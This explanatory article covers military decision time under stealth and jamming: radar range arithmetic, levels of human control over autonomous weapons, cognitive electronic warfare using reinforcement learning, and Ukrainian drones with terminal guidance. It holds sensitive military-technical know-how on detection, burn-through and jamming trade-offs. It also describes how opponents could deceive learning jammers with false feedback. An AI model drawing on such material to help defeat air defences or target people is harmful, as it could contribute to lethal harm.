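# AI and fast military decisions under stealth and electronic warfare

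## Why stealth and jamming shorten decisions

Stealth and electronic warfare both deny an opponent information. Stealth aircraft, ships and missiles have shapes and coatings that reflect less energy back to an opponent's radar. Electronic warfare uses radio energy to detect, deceive or block an opponent's radars, radios and navigation, and to protect one's own. Its best-known form is jamming, which means sending noise or false signals so that a receiver cannot pick out the signal it needs. Both sides jammed radars in the Second World War, and the United States first used stealth aircraft in combat in 1989.

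A defender who detects an attacker late has little time to act, and a drone operator whose radio link fails can no longer control the drone. More recently, armed forces have responded to both problems by increasingly letting software do work that people used to do, such as sorting radar returns, steering a weapon over its last kilometres or, in some systems, deciding to fire. Whether they need to do so depends largely on how much time is available, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of that time.

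### The kill chain and the OODA loop

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to checking whether an attack on it worked. American doctrine calls these steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, the radar of a missile battery defending a city finds a moving object. The crew identifies the object as hostile, friendly or civilian, and the radar tracks it closely enough to predict its path. A commander chooses it over other possible targets and picks a weapon. The battery fires, and the crew checks whether the object is still flying.

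Every step takes time and depends on the one before it, but software can take over one step and leave the others to people. Delegation means giving a machine authority to take a step without a person approving it each time. How much this matters depends on the step, since a computer that updates a track holds far less authority than one that declares the track hostile.

The observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd, describes decision-making as a contest between two sides. Each side observes the situation, orients itself by fitting what it sees to what it knows and expects, decides, and acts. The action changes what both sides observe next. The side that completes the loop faster acts on more current information, while its opponent responds to a situation that no longer exists. In the mid-2000s the Pentagon's research agency DARPA tried to build this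 advantage into software with Deep Green, which was meant to generate and compare courses of action for a commander. Chinese military researchers studied Deep Green closely, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report on Chinese military thinking about AI. But speed helps only if the orientation is right, so a crew that mistakes an airliner for a bomber gains nothing by finishing the loop sooner.

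### Who approves the attack

Discussions of delegation usually distinguish three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the system can carry it out. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without authorisation, supervision or intervention, according to an opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, so the term covers weapons at the last two levels, though governments' legal definitions differ.

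A single system can move between levels. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes a defensive system that fires at incoming rockets at once but waits for an operator when something as large as an aircraft enters the defended airspace. It also describes operators "falling off the loop" when the machine works too fast for them to follow. Zweibelson calls the article a thought piece about the coming century, but the problem can occur without futuristic machines, because a supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand a situation has no real control over a weapon that fires after two seconds.

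A high volume of targets can also weaken human approval. The Ukrainian targeting platform Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, The Cipher Brief reports, and people still validate the targets. At that rate, they would have to validate one every 50 seconds, day and night. A large, rested staff might keep up, but a small, tired one may slide into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The article raises this as a question about Ukraine, not as a finding. Still, it is a good reason to ask whether the people approving targets have time to think, even when a system is labeled "human in the loop".

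### How stealth cuts decision time

Decision time is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can still work. The simplest estimate is the usable detection range divided by the closing speed. If a radar detects an ordinary aircraft 300 km away, flying straight towards it at 300 metres per second (1,080 km/h), the defender has 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

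Stealth reduces the range. The relevant quantity is the radar cross-section, a measure, in square metres, of how strongly an object reflects radar. It is not the object's physical size, since shape, material, viewing angle and radar frequency all affect it. A radar sends out a pulse, which spreads as it travels, so the power reaching each square metre falls with the square of the distance. The target reflects some of that power, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, which brings in the square of the distance a second time. For a given radar, then:

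echo strength ∝ radar cross-section ÷ range⁴

The radar detects the target once the echo rises above some minimum. Solving for the range at which that happens gives:

detection range ∝ (radar cross-section)^¼

This fourth root makes stealth hard to achieve. Halving the cross-section shortens the detection range by only 16 percent, and halving the range requires cutting the cross-section to a sixteenth. But an aircraft with a thousandth of the original cross-section is detected at about 53 km instead of 300, because the fourth root of 1,000 is about 5.6. At the same speed, the defending crew now has about 178 seconds for identification, tracking, choosing a target and any call to a higher headquarters.

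The 178 seconds overstates the time available, because it runs until the aircraft is overhead. The defender has to act before the attacker releases its weapons, and an interceptor needs time to fly. Suppose the defender has to act by the time the aircraft is 40 km away. That leaves 260 km of warning, or about 867 seconds, against the ordinary aircraft, but only about 13 km, or 44 seconds, against the stealthy one. The 40 km cutoff removes 13 percent of the warning time for the ordinary aircraft and three-quarters of it for the stealthy one.

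These illustrations do not describe the performance of any real radar. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying aircraft whatever their radar cross-section. An aircraft that reflects very little from the front may also reflect much more from the side or at another frequency.

### Why jamming makes stealth more effective

An aircraft can also carry a jammer to drown its own echo in noise. Here the geometry favours the aircraft at long range. The jamming travels only one way, from the aircraft to the radar, so it weakens with the square of the distance, while the echo weakens with the fourth power. As the aircraft comes closer the balance shifts. Each time the distance halves, the jamming reaching the radar becomes four times stronger and the echo sixteen times stronger. Eventually the echo stands out. The distance at which the radar can see the aircraft despite the aircraft's own jammer is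 the burn-through range, and for a given radar and jammer:

burn-through range ∝ (radar cross-section)^½

Cutting an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the burn-through range more than it shortens the detection range without jamming, because the first varies with the square root of cross-section and the second with the fourth root. If the burn-through range against the ordinary aircraft is 30 km, a thousandfold cut in cross-section divides it by about 32, leaving roughly 1 km. The table combines the effects of stealth and jamming, with the aircraft still flying at 300 metres per second.

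| | Ordinary aircraft | Cross-section cut a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 300 km, 1,000 seconds | about 53 km, about 178 seconds |
| Aircraft carries a jammer | 30 km, 100 seconds | about 1 km, about 3 seconds |

In this example, jamming alone divides the detection range by ten, and stealth alone divides it by 5.6. The radar detects an aircraft with both at about 1 km, rather than the little over 5 km that multiplying the two factors would give, because a weaker echo is also easier for jamming to hide. The stealthy aircraft could instead keep the burn-through range at 30 km with a thousandth of the jamming power.

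The square-root rule holds for an aircraft that carries its own jammer. If a separate aircraft does the jamming from a fixed distance, the noise does not grow stronger as the attacker approaches, and the fourth root applies again. The thousandfold cut then reduces the range from 30 km to about 5 km. Many radars can also resist noise, so more jamming power does not always give more protection.

Jamming also helps the defender detect the attacker. A jammer is a powerful radio transmitter, so the defender can infer from noise on the screen that someone is probably there and roughly in which direction. The crew may know early that something is coming but still lack the distance, number and identity it needs to decide whether to fire. It then runs out of time partway through the kill chain, after detection but before the harder steps are complete.

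### When the operator loses the link

Jamming also affects the attacker's weapons. A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives commands, and many drones find their position from navigation satellites. Both depend on weak radio signals. Satellite navigation signals travel about 20,000 km to the receiver, and a drone deep in enemy territory may be much closer to a jammer than to its operator. If the jammer is 1 km away and the operator 10 km away, and both transmit with equal power in the drone's direction, the jamming arrives a hundred times stronger than the command.

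When jamming cuts a drone's control link, the operator loses time to make decisions, regardless of closing speed. The drone may have minutes of flight left, but the operator can no longer control it. Amir Husain, who headed the AI company SparkCognition, and John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, argue for onboard autonomy partly because remotely piloted aircraft remain vulnerable to jamming and lost communications. They add that the delay in the link would make fast air-to-air combat difficult even without a jammer.

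But a broken link does not by itself require a machine to choose targets. Designers can have the drone turn back, land, circle until the link returns or fly on to a stored position, provided it can navigate without satellites. They can also use terminal guidance, in which onboard image recognition steers the weapon through the last part of its flight, to finish an attack on a target that the operator picked before the link failed. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine and that most systems use autonomy for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming or collision avoidance. Jamming is a strong reason to use software that can steer, but letting software select what to attack needs further justification.

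### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

Some writers conclude that, as the time for decisions shrinks, people will have to withdraw from most of the decision-making process. Two terms for this idea recur in the literature, and both were first used in predictions.

"Hyperwar", in its current sense, comes from "On Hyperwar", an article that Allen and Husain published in July 2017 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. They note that in the Second World War the word referred to a global war with many theatres at once. They redefined it as a type of conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop, so that each pass becomes nearly instantaneous.

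They argue that people tire and can make only so many decisions before they need rest, while software does not tire and is easy to copy. An armed force could therefore have an almost unlimited supply of decisions, and could use them to mass large numbers of sensors and weapons at one point, strike and scatter again. As evidence of human limits, they cite a finding, which they credit to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that judges short of glucose decide appeals badly. Deciding appeals is quite different from operating a missile battery, and the argument is not based on decision times measured in battle.

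Husain has also given different accounts of how close hyperwar is. In an August 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, he said that hyperwar "is here". Yet he also expected that pulling the trigger might still require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict, and that people would decide whether to start a war. In a 2021 article for NDU Press, he described hyperwar as something that developments in AI "could lead to". As the head of an AI company, he had a commercial interest in the prediction, which is a reason to ask for evidence.

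In 2017, Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that certain thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected a "battlefield singularity", a point at which the human mind could no longer keep pace with combat. The term is widely used, but her note for it cites only one article, which Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College published on 18 March 2016. That month, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which Kania says made a deep impression on the PLA.

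*Hyperwar*, an excerpt from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, translates the central passage of Chen's article. Chen predicts that combat will speed up until the human brain "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". Scharre also wrote the preface to Kania's report, and both of them rely on Chen's article, so their accounts should not count as separate evidence of a Chinese doctrine. Scharre considers a war beyond human control unlikely in the near or middle term.

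Kania described PLA thinking on AI as early speculation without a consensus, and quoted Chinese authors who warned that AI is not "all powerful". She outlined a future in which commanders stay on the loop and keep ultimate authority while machines make the individual combat decisions. She also noted that senior PLA officers are reluctant to delegate to their subordinates, and that AI might appeal to them as a way to bypass those subordinates.

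Later Chinese writing also emphasises speed. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a 2021 report by the American research organisation CNA, surveyed 52 articles that Chinese party, government and military outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. It found that most of the writers did not explicitly define "intelligent warfare", but that they argued it would accelerate the whole OODA loop, from collecting intelligence to making the decision. However, NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* lists political risk, bias, poor reliability and a lack of trustworthy data and talent among the obstacles to building AI command systems in China. These sources are good evidence of what some officers and analysts expect, but much weaker evidence of how future battles will go.

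### Four ways to respond

Allen, Husain and Chen all move from faster combat to machine decisions. A commander who is short of time has other options, and a slightly fuller version of the earlier estimate shows where they come in:

decision time = (detection range − range at the last useful moment) ÷ closing speed

The defender can respond if its kill chain takes less time than is available. It can therefore try to gain more time or speed up the chain.

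Detecting a threat earlier leaves more time to decide. The fourth-power law makes this difficult for a single radar, which would have to be a thousand times more sensitive to bring the detection range for the stealthy aircraft back to 300 km. Greater sensitivity also tends to produce more false alarms. It is often more practical to place sensors further forward, look from several angles, or use other frequencies and types of sensor. For a jammed drone, the equivalent of earlier detection is a link that is harder to break.

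A commander can shorten the chain of decisions by authorising a crew in advance to fire at anything that enters a certain zone above a certain speed and does not answer the radio. The crew then does not have to call headquarters during an attack. The commander makes the judgement calmly, but without knowing the particular case, and an airliner with a broken radio might meet the conditions. This does not require AI, since a person can still identify the target and fire.

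Automating goes further, because software carries out the step itself. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to detect and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each intercept. It combines automation with advance authorisation, since it fires under rules that people have set. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass drone attack, requiring approval for every shot could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. This argument is strongest when the targets are uncrewed, arrive in large numbers and leave almost no time to respond. It applies less easily to targets with people in them.

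The remaining option is to make forces able to survive an attack and still respond, using hardened shelters, dispersed aircraft, mobile launchers and spare command posts. The last useful moment to decide then comes later, and for some decisions it can come after the first impact. This option is expensive and does little for a city or a lone ship, which needs to stop the missile before it lands. But it is the only one of the four that lets a commander wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

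Most armed forces combine these measures. Anyone who claims that speed made delegation necessary therefore has to show that people could not have completed the step in the time available, and that earlier warning, standing orders or sturdier forces could not reasonably have given them enough time. A ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile may well be able to show this, but a headquarters drawing up tomorrow's target list will find it much harder.

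## Electronic warfare systems that learn new signals

A jammer works best against a radar that engineers have already studied. When a radar transmits an unfamiliar signal, an aircraft's crew may have less than a minute to respond, but the engineers who normally prepare the response need weeks or months. Since 2010 the US military has tried to shorten this delay with cognitive electronic warfare, in which software classifies unfamiliar signals, chooses a response and learns from the result during the mission.

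### The threat library

Many military aircraft carry a radar warning receiver, which listens for radars that may be tracking them. The receiver measures features of each signal, such as its frequency, pulse length and pulse repetition rate, and compares them with a threat library, a file that describes known radars. If it finds a match, the crew learns which radar is nearby, and the aircraft can use a response that engineers chose before the mission. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, compares this to a memory game.

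Keeping the library current takes many people. Aircraft and other collectors record signals, and analysts work out which emitter produced them. Programmers then write an update, testers check it, and maintenance crews load it onto each aircraft. The Air Force calls this electronic warfare integrated reprogramming. Even the F-35 depends on this process. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, the aircraft's sensor data go back to centres in the United States after it lands, and engineers there decide whether a change is significant enough for an update.

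RAND's researchers asked the people who do this work how long each step takes. For the best case, they assumed an emergency update for a single radar or jammer.

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse the signal | Up to 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Build a description of the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
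| Write the new library file | Within 1 week | 6 months | Never, for lack of intelligence |
| Load it onto the aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

The table leaves out testing. Testers can check a library file in hours, but testing a change to the F-16's flight software took at least nine months. The figures are estimates from interviews in 2021, and the researchers did not time the process themselves.

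The Air Force has since tried to speed up reprogramming. In September 2024 Colonel Larry Fenner, the new commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which does much of this work, wanted fixes to reach operational units less than three hours after they discovered a problem, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. In April 2025 the service reactivated a squadron to support the work, according to DefenseScoop (2025). That September, Fenner said the wing had halved reprogramming time in some cases, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). That is an improvement, but reprogramming takes weeks, so half the time is still far longer than three hours.

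### When the library has no entry

The library method suited radars whose circuits kept their signals in the same form for years. Joshua Niedzwiecki of the defence company BAE Systems recalls that when American forces faced the SA-2 missile's radar over Vietnam, experts spent months in a laboratory working out a response. In Popular Science's *BAE Systems Wants To Defeat Jammers With Thinking Machines*, he says that a modern radar can change its frequency, pulse width and bandwidth with every pulse.

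A software-defined radar shapes its signal with software rather than fixed circuitry. Its operators can keep a "war reserve" mode that they never transmit in peacetime. Collectors have no chance to record it, so the receiver's library has no entry for the mode when the radar first uses it in combat. The receiver may report an unknown signal, or it may find a near match with a different radar and prompt the wrong response. Some radars also use signals that resemble commercial communications, which the receiver may dismiss as civilian traffic.

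Karen Haigh, co-author of a textbook on cognitive electronic warfare, warns in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* that unfamiliar emitters can be lethal in less than a minute. Even an update that takes three hours would come too late for the first aircraft to meet such a signal and could protect only later missions.

Vedula and colleagues conclude that Air Force systems must be able to reprogram in seconds to minutes, because the most advanced threats can adapt that quickly or soon will. But they say a year or more may be enough for simple radars that change slowly, and hours or days may be enough in wartime against less capable opponents. They base the seconds-to-minutes requirement on interviews, military doctrine and invented scenarios, not on measured combat losses. It is a reasonable estimate of what a pilot would need, but it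 does not show that learning software can meet that need.

### The cognitive loop

A cognitive system starts by detecting pulses among noise. The designer sets a threshold for how strong a pulse must be to count. A low threshold catches faint radars but raises the false alarm rate, so the software has to process more false signals.

Next, the software sorts the mixed pulses from many radars by emitter, using features such as direction, frequency and timing. A radar that changes frequency with every pulse makes this difficult, because its pulses may look as if they came from several radars.

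The software then classifies each group using a classifier trained by supervised learning. Engineers give the classifier many recorded or simulated signals, each labelled with the correct emitter, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Unlike a lookup table, a trained classifier can often recognise a distorted or incomplete signal. But an ordinary classifier always assigns one of its labels, even when none fits, so it needs an additional rule to flag a signal as unknown when the signal is not similar enough to any training example.

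Software that flags new signals often raises false alarms when such signals are rare. Suppose a receiver detects 1,000 emitters in a day and 5 of them are new. If the software flags 90 percent of the new emitters and 2 percent of the familiar ones, it raises about 24 flags, of which only 4 or 5 are correct. A stricter rule would reduce the false flags, but the software would mistake more new emitters for familiar ones.

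After classifying the signal, the system estimates how dangerous the emitter is and chooses a response. It transmits, then monitors the opponent's behaviour for a change. For example, a radar that was tracking the aircraft may go back to searching the sky. *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026) describes this as comparing expected with observed effects. The system uses the difference to update its estimate of which responses work, then repeats the process.

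### Learning which response works

Choosing a response is a reinforcement learning problem, in which software tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, that measures how well each one worked. The simplest version is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown odds.

Take three abstract responses, A, B and C. From experience with familiar radars, the software starts with estimates that A works 60 percent of the time, B 50 percent and C 40 percent. After each attempt it records 1 for success or 0 for failure and moves its estimate halfway towards that result:

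new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (result − old estimate)

Response C works against a new radar 80 percent of the time, B 30 percent and A 20 percent. The software does not have these figures, so it picks the response with the highest estimated success rate.

| Attempt | Response | Result | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
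| 1 | A | Fails | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | B | Fails | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | C | Works | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 4 | C | Works | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Here the software finds the best response on the third attempt. But if B had worked on the second attempt, B's estimate would have risen to 0.75, and the software might have kept using B without ever trying C. Designers guard against this by making the software occasionally pick a response at random, which is called exploration. Doing so once in every ten attempts lowers the software's long-run success rate from 80 to about 76 percent. That drop matters little in a laboratory, but in combat a failed random response could expose the aircraft at the wrong moment.

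Real systems have far too many combinations of settings to try one by one. Haigh counts more than 1,000 controllable settings per transceiver. The software therefore has to use the results of similar responses to estimate how an untried one would perform.

The example also assumes that the odds stay the same. A radar crew that notices C working can change the radar's behaviour, and radars can use learning software too. The U.S. Army's *Army fast-tracks adaptable radars for congested environments* describes how researchers used machine learning to learn how interference changes and to find clear frequencies for a radar.

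Suppose C stops working altogether after the fourth attempt. Its estimated success rate falls to about 0.43 after one failure and 0.21 after two, and the software switches to A. If the software instead averaged over a long record, say 80 successes in 100 attempts, C would have to fail 167 times in a row before its average dropped below A's 0.30. A short memory lets the software adapt quickly, but two unlucky failures are then enough to make it abandon a response that still works most of the time. The right length of memory depends on how quickly the opponent adapts, which is hard to know in advance.

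### BLADE and ARC

DARPA began its Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare programme, BLADE, in 2010. It targeted radio links, including battlefield radios and the mobile phones that insurgents used to set off roadside bombs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025). A network of jammers was meant to detect a new signal, learn how to jam it and check whether the jamming worked, all in the field, without sending the signal back to a laboratory. Lockheed Martin (2016), the main contractor, announced that the system had countered advanced wireless threats during airborne tests "in minutes, not months". DARPA's *BLADE* page now lists the programme as complete.

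Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), which began in 2012, applied the same idea to radars. DARPA set it four tasks: isolating an unknown radar signal among others, working out the threat, generating a response and judging from the radar's observable behaviour whether the response had worked. According to Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*, BAE Systems said that during the second phase it had countered advanced threats in a "closed-loop test environment", where the threat can react to the jammer. I-Connect007's *BAE Systems Extends Cognitive Electronic Warfare Development for DARPA* reports that the third phase included plans to move the technology onto aircraft such as fifth-generation fighters.

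These announcements show that the contractors had working prototypes but are weak evidence of how the systems would perform in war. The companies had a reason to report good results, and secrecy prevented outsiders from checking their claims. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, Paul Tilghman, a DARPA programme manager, would not discuss testing techniques, but he said that tests had moved outside the laboratory and predicted that the technology would be available in five to ten years.

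Vedula and colleagues also mention an early DARPA experiment in which a neural network learned to recognise how a signal carries information, for example by varying its strength (AM) or its frequency (FM). Tilghman called the test problems relatively simple. Recognising AM or FM is much easier than choosing a response to a hostile radar that may react.

The label "cognitive" can also make a system sound more advanced than it is. RAND's researchers class BLADE and ARC as adaptive electronic warfare, a less ambitious category that needs less training data, while Tilghman calls them cognitive. Haigh reserves the word for systems that keep learning after deployment. A jammer that selects from a flexible set of rules may be very useful, but it is not by itself evidence that learning in combat works.

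### Tests and equipment in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that forces had deployed some cognitive tools for testing and evaluation, but had not yet fully integrated them or put them into operational use. Under a $6.4 million Air Force contract from 2024, the Southwest Research Institute in Texas is developing software that extracts features from radar signals, groups millions of pulses and identifies signals missing from threat libraries. This work covers the early part of the loop but doesn't address the harder problem of determining whether a response worked.

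In March 2026, the American defence companies L3Harris and Shield AI tested autonomous electronic warfare with drones in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects real equipment to a simulated battlefield (Taylor, 2026, *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI*). Software combined threat data from several drones, and one drone then used this shared picture to identify suitable operating areas and manoeuvre.

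A first flight test had taken place by July. The software redirected drones to safer areas in real time to avoid hostile emissions, according to *L3Harris và Shield AI trình diễn hệ thống AI tự điều khiển*, from the Vietnamese outlet Soha. *Дрони почали ухвалювати рішення без людини*, from РБК-Україна, adds that another component helped recognise unknown emitters. These are again company claims. They are evidence that software can sense a threat and steer around it in flight, which is a different skill from learning to jam an unfamiliar radar.

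The most concrete move towards combat involves a simpler system, a jamming pod called Angry Kitten. Engineers at a US Navy weapons centre and the Georgia Tech Research Institute developed it so that American pilots could practise against hostile jamming. It first flew in 2017. In March 2026 the weapons centre announced in DVIDS's *NAWCWD engineers turned a threat simulator into an offensive electronic attack weapon* (2026) that the pod was heading to contested airspace as a weapon. Government programmers can update its responses in days instead of waiting months for a contractor.

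In this account, people still write Angry Kitten's updates, so it is an alternative to learning software, at least where a delay of days is acceptable. It cannot help a pilot in the first minute of facing an unknown signal, but engineers can inspect an update before it is used in combat.

### Why learning in combat is hard

Supervised classifiers need many labelled examples, but the most important signals are the hardest to collect because opponents avoid transmitting in their wartime modes in peacetime. The recordings that armed forces do have are often of low quality, out of date or unlabelled. Vedula and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 80 percent of the work on a machine-learning system goes into collecting and curating data. They suggest installing learning software first on intelligence aircraft such as the RC-135 Rivet Joint, running it on stored recordings and saving the data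 from every fighter mission. Simulations can fill some of the gaps, but they include only the radar behaviour that their designers thought of.

Haigh proposes combining machine learning with knowledge of physics and engineering, so that a system can learn from a single observation. Engineers would train most of the model before the mission, and the aircraft would retrain only a small part in flight. The approach is plausible because physics limits what any radar can do. However, Haigh describes it only as a general pattern and gives no measured results from a jammer.

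Whether a response worked is also hard to measure. A radio that learns to avoid jamming can count transmission errors because its own side controls both ends of the link, but a jammer's effect must be inferred from outside the target system. A radar may stop tracking an aircraft because the jamming worked, because the crew switched it off or because a hill got in the way. If the software in the bandit example misclassified 30 percent of its results, C would appear to work 62 percent of the time instead of 80, and B 42 percent instead of 30. The software would need about eight times as many attempts to tell the two apart with the same confidence. Additional receivers in other places could reduce such errors if the aircraft can share their data.

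An opponent can also cause these errors on purpose. If a radar crew pretends to lose the aircraft whenever the jammer uses B, and appears unaffected by C, the software learns to prefer B, the weaker response. The crew could also transmit misleading signals in peacetime to get them into the training data, or make a dangerous signal resemble a harmless one.

Haigh acknowledges in JED's *FTCN Replay* that no system is foolproof against an adversary, and considers varied training data the most effective protection. She cites a 2017 study in which researchers fooled a stop-sign classifier with sticky notes, and attributes the failure to narrow training data. The study is weak evidence of how often such tricks would defeat a jammer, because a radar signal in combat is very different from a road sign. Haigh also suggests keeping data encrypted while the software processes them. Encryption can stop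 an opponent from reading the calculations, but it does not protect against false signals that arrive through the antenna.

Armed forces normally test and approve a fixed version of software, but a system that learns in flight may no longer match that version when the aircraft lands. Vedula and colleagues point out that identical systems on two aircraft could learn different things, so that only one classifies a given emitter as a threat. They also warn that a system might learn quirks of the test equipment instead of features of the enemy radars that the equipment imitates.

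Haigh argues that testers should evaluate the learning process instead of the finished model. They could measure how quickly a system learns, how it handles surprises and whether its confidence estimates are reliable. This is sensible, but a system that performs well on average may still respond unsafely to a particular new signal. Engineers can limit the damage by allowing only part of the system to learn and by fixing the power and frequencies it may use and the areas where it may transmit.

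### What people delegate to a learning jammer

Automatic jamming is older than machine learning. When a receiver matches a radar's signal to its library, the jammer can send the stored response within milliseconds, too fast for a crew to approve each transmission. Engineers have studied that radar and chosen the response in advance. When a cognitive system meets a signal that nobody has seen before, its software chooses the response and then assesses whether it worked. Armed forces are therefore now delegating the judgement that people used to exercise before the mission.

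The need for this delegation depends on the step. Software has to handle the detailed timing because a person cannot react between two pulses, but some decisions allow more time. The National Interest describes how electronic warfare officers aboard the Navy's EA-18G Growler and the older EA-6B Prowler could, to an extent, analyse an unknown signal and find a way to jam it in real time, although the result depended heavily on the officer's skill. An officer with half a minute could decide whether jamming is appropriate and leave the details to the machine, but a pilot who is alone in a fighter and facing a missile may not have time to make that decision.

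Tilghman argues in AFCEA that electronic warfare is a good place for autonomy because "we're not asking AI to control a lethal system". He says the system can correct a mistake almost immediately, while failing to respond may have very serious consequences. He would allow full autonomy within "the right constrained profile". This is a good argument for letting software jam a radar that is guiding a missile at the aircraft, because a decision to jam, unlike a decision to kill, can be reversed by stopping the transmission.

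But the argument applies only to jamming. If the system passes its classification to a missile that homes in on radars, a mistaken label could get people killed. Requiring a person to approve the strike may not prevent this, because of automation bias. Jamming can also be lethal, since interference with satellite navigation may cause a bomb to miss its target and hit something else.

Jamming can also put friendly forces at risk. An aircraft's jammer can block that aircraft's own radio. Vedula and colleagues mention this problem when discussing systems that cancel such interference. Other aircraft in the formation may miss a warning or an order to stop an attack. An unnecessary transmission can also reveal an aircraft that was trying to stay hidden.

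Civilians use much of the same spectrum as militaries. The Hudson Institute notes that walls, boundaries and exclusion zones cannot easily contain electromagnetic energy, and that military uses are hard to separate from civilian ones. The mobile phones that BLADE was meant to counter look much like the phones people use to call an ambulance. If the reward measures only the effect on the target, the software is not penalized for a response that also cuts off a hospital. Designers can add a penalty for such harm, but the aircraft may be unable to detect it. Fixed limits on frequency, power and area are therefore safer than relying on the system to learn to avoid harming civilians.

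Jamming may also look like the start of an attack, because attackers often jam air defences before they strike. On a tense peacetime patrol, a crew might leave an unfamiliar radar alone or turn away from it. Software rewarded for disrupting radars may start jamming within milliseconds, then explore by trying several responses in a row. The radar crew cannot tell whether a commander ordered the jamming or the software is exploring, and an automatic response from their side could escalate the exchange. A commander can reduce this risk by limiting the system on such patrols to listening, classifying and recommending until a person enables jamming.

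## Ukrainian drones that attack without a radio link

Ukraine and Russia both depend on small attack drones that pilots steer by radio, and each side jams the other's radios. Engineers in both countries have responded by adding terminal guidance, which lets a drone finish its attack after the link fails. A person usually still picks the target. A smaller number of drones, mainly Russian, also let software pick the target, and in July 2026 one of them killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia.

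The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, often a quadcopter carrying explosives, which the pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, more than 1.5 million of them FPVs, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, attributes 95 percent of battlefield strikes to drones. That figure includes drones with and without onboard guidance.

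### How a pilot loses the drone

An FPV pilot needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive video. The command receiver is on the drone, which flies towards the jammer, while the video receiver stays with the pilot, often kilometres away. Near the target, the pilot may therefore still see the video but be unable to steer.

CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) takes 8 to 12 seconds to cross that distance. In that time, a truck driving at 10 metres per second moves 80 to 120 metres, so a drone that holds its course will miss it.

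Links also fail without enemy jamming. A hill or building can block the signal as a drone descends to attack. Ukrainian jammers also sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds, according to CSIS. A truck can move 20 to 30 metres in that time. Steering software would help with all of these problems.

When commands stop arriving, the pilot can no longer correct for wind or follow a moving target. Terminal guidance takes over this steering, but the pilot still cannot call off the attack, for instance if the target turns out to be an ambulance. When the video stops, the pilot also cannot check what the drone is about to hit.

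### Navigation, tracking and choosing a target

News reports call a drone an "AI drone" whether it uses software to find its way, to follow a target that a person has chosen, or to choose the target.

Visual navigation lets a drone find its position when jamming blocks satellite signals. Kyiv Post's *Russian AI Drone Swarm?* explains that a drone can also estimate its position by measuring its own acceleration and turns, but small errors add up. If the error grows by 2 percent of the distance flown, the drone is 2 km off course after 100 km. To correct the error, software compares the camera's view with stored satellite images, matching features such as roads and rivers.

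An industry representative told CSIS that some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate this way. They have to cross a 60 km strip of Russian jamming along the border, often on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. Yet the Lyutyi, one of the best-known of these drones, still made its final approach mainly under manual control. A drone can therefore navigate by itself for hundreds of kilometres without deciding what to attack.

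Cameras can fail in darkness, fog and snow, so engineers keep looking for other ways to guide drones. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) describes Ukrainian researchers examining a Russian Geran drone's sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, possibly for navigation. They estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three.

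Target tracking begins after the pilot finds a target and confirms it on the screen. The software stores an image of the target, finds the target again in each new frame and keeps the drone pointed at it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this to CSIS with a moving truck. The pilot flipped a switch, a red square appeared around the truck, and one algorithm tracked the truck while another flew the drone.

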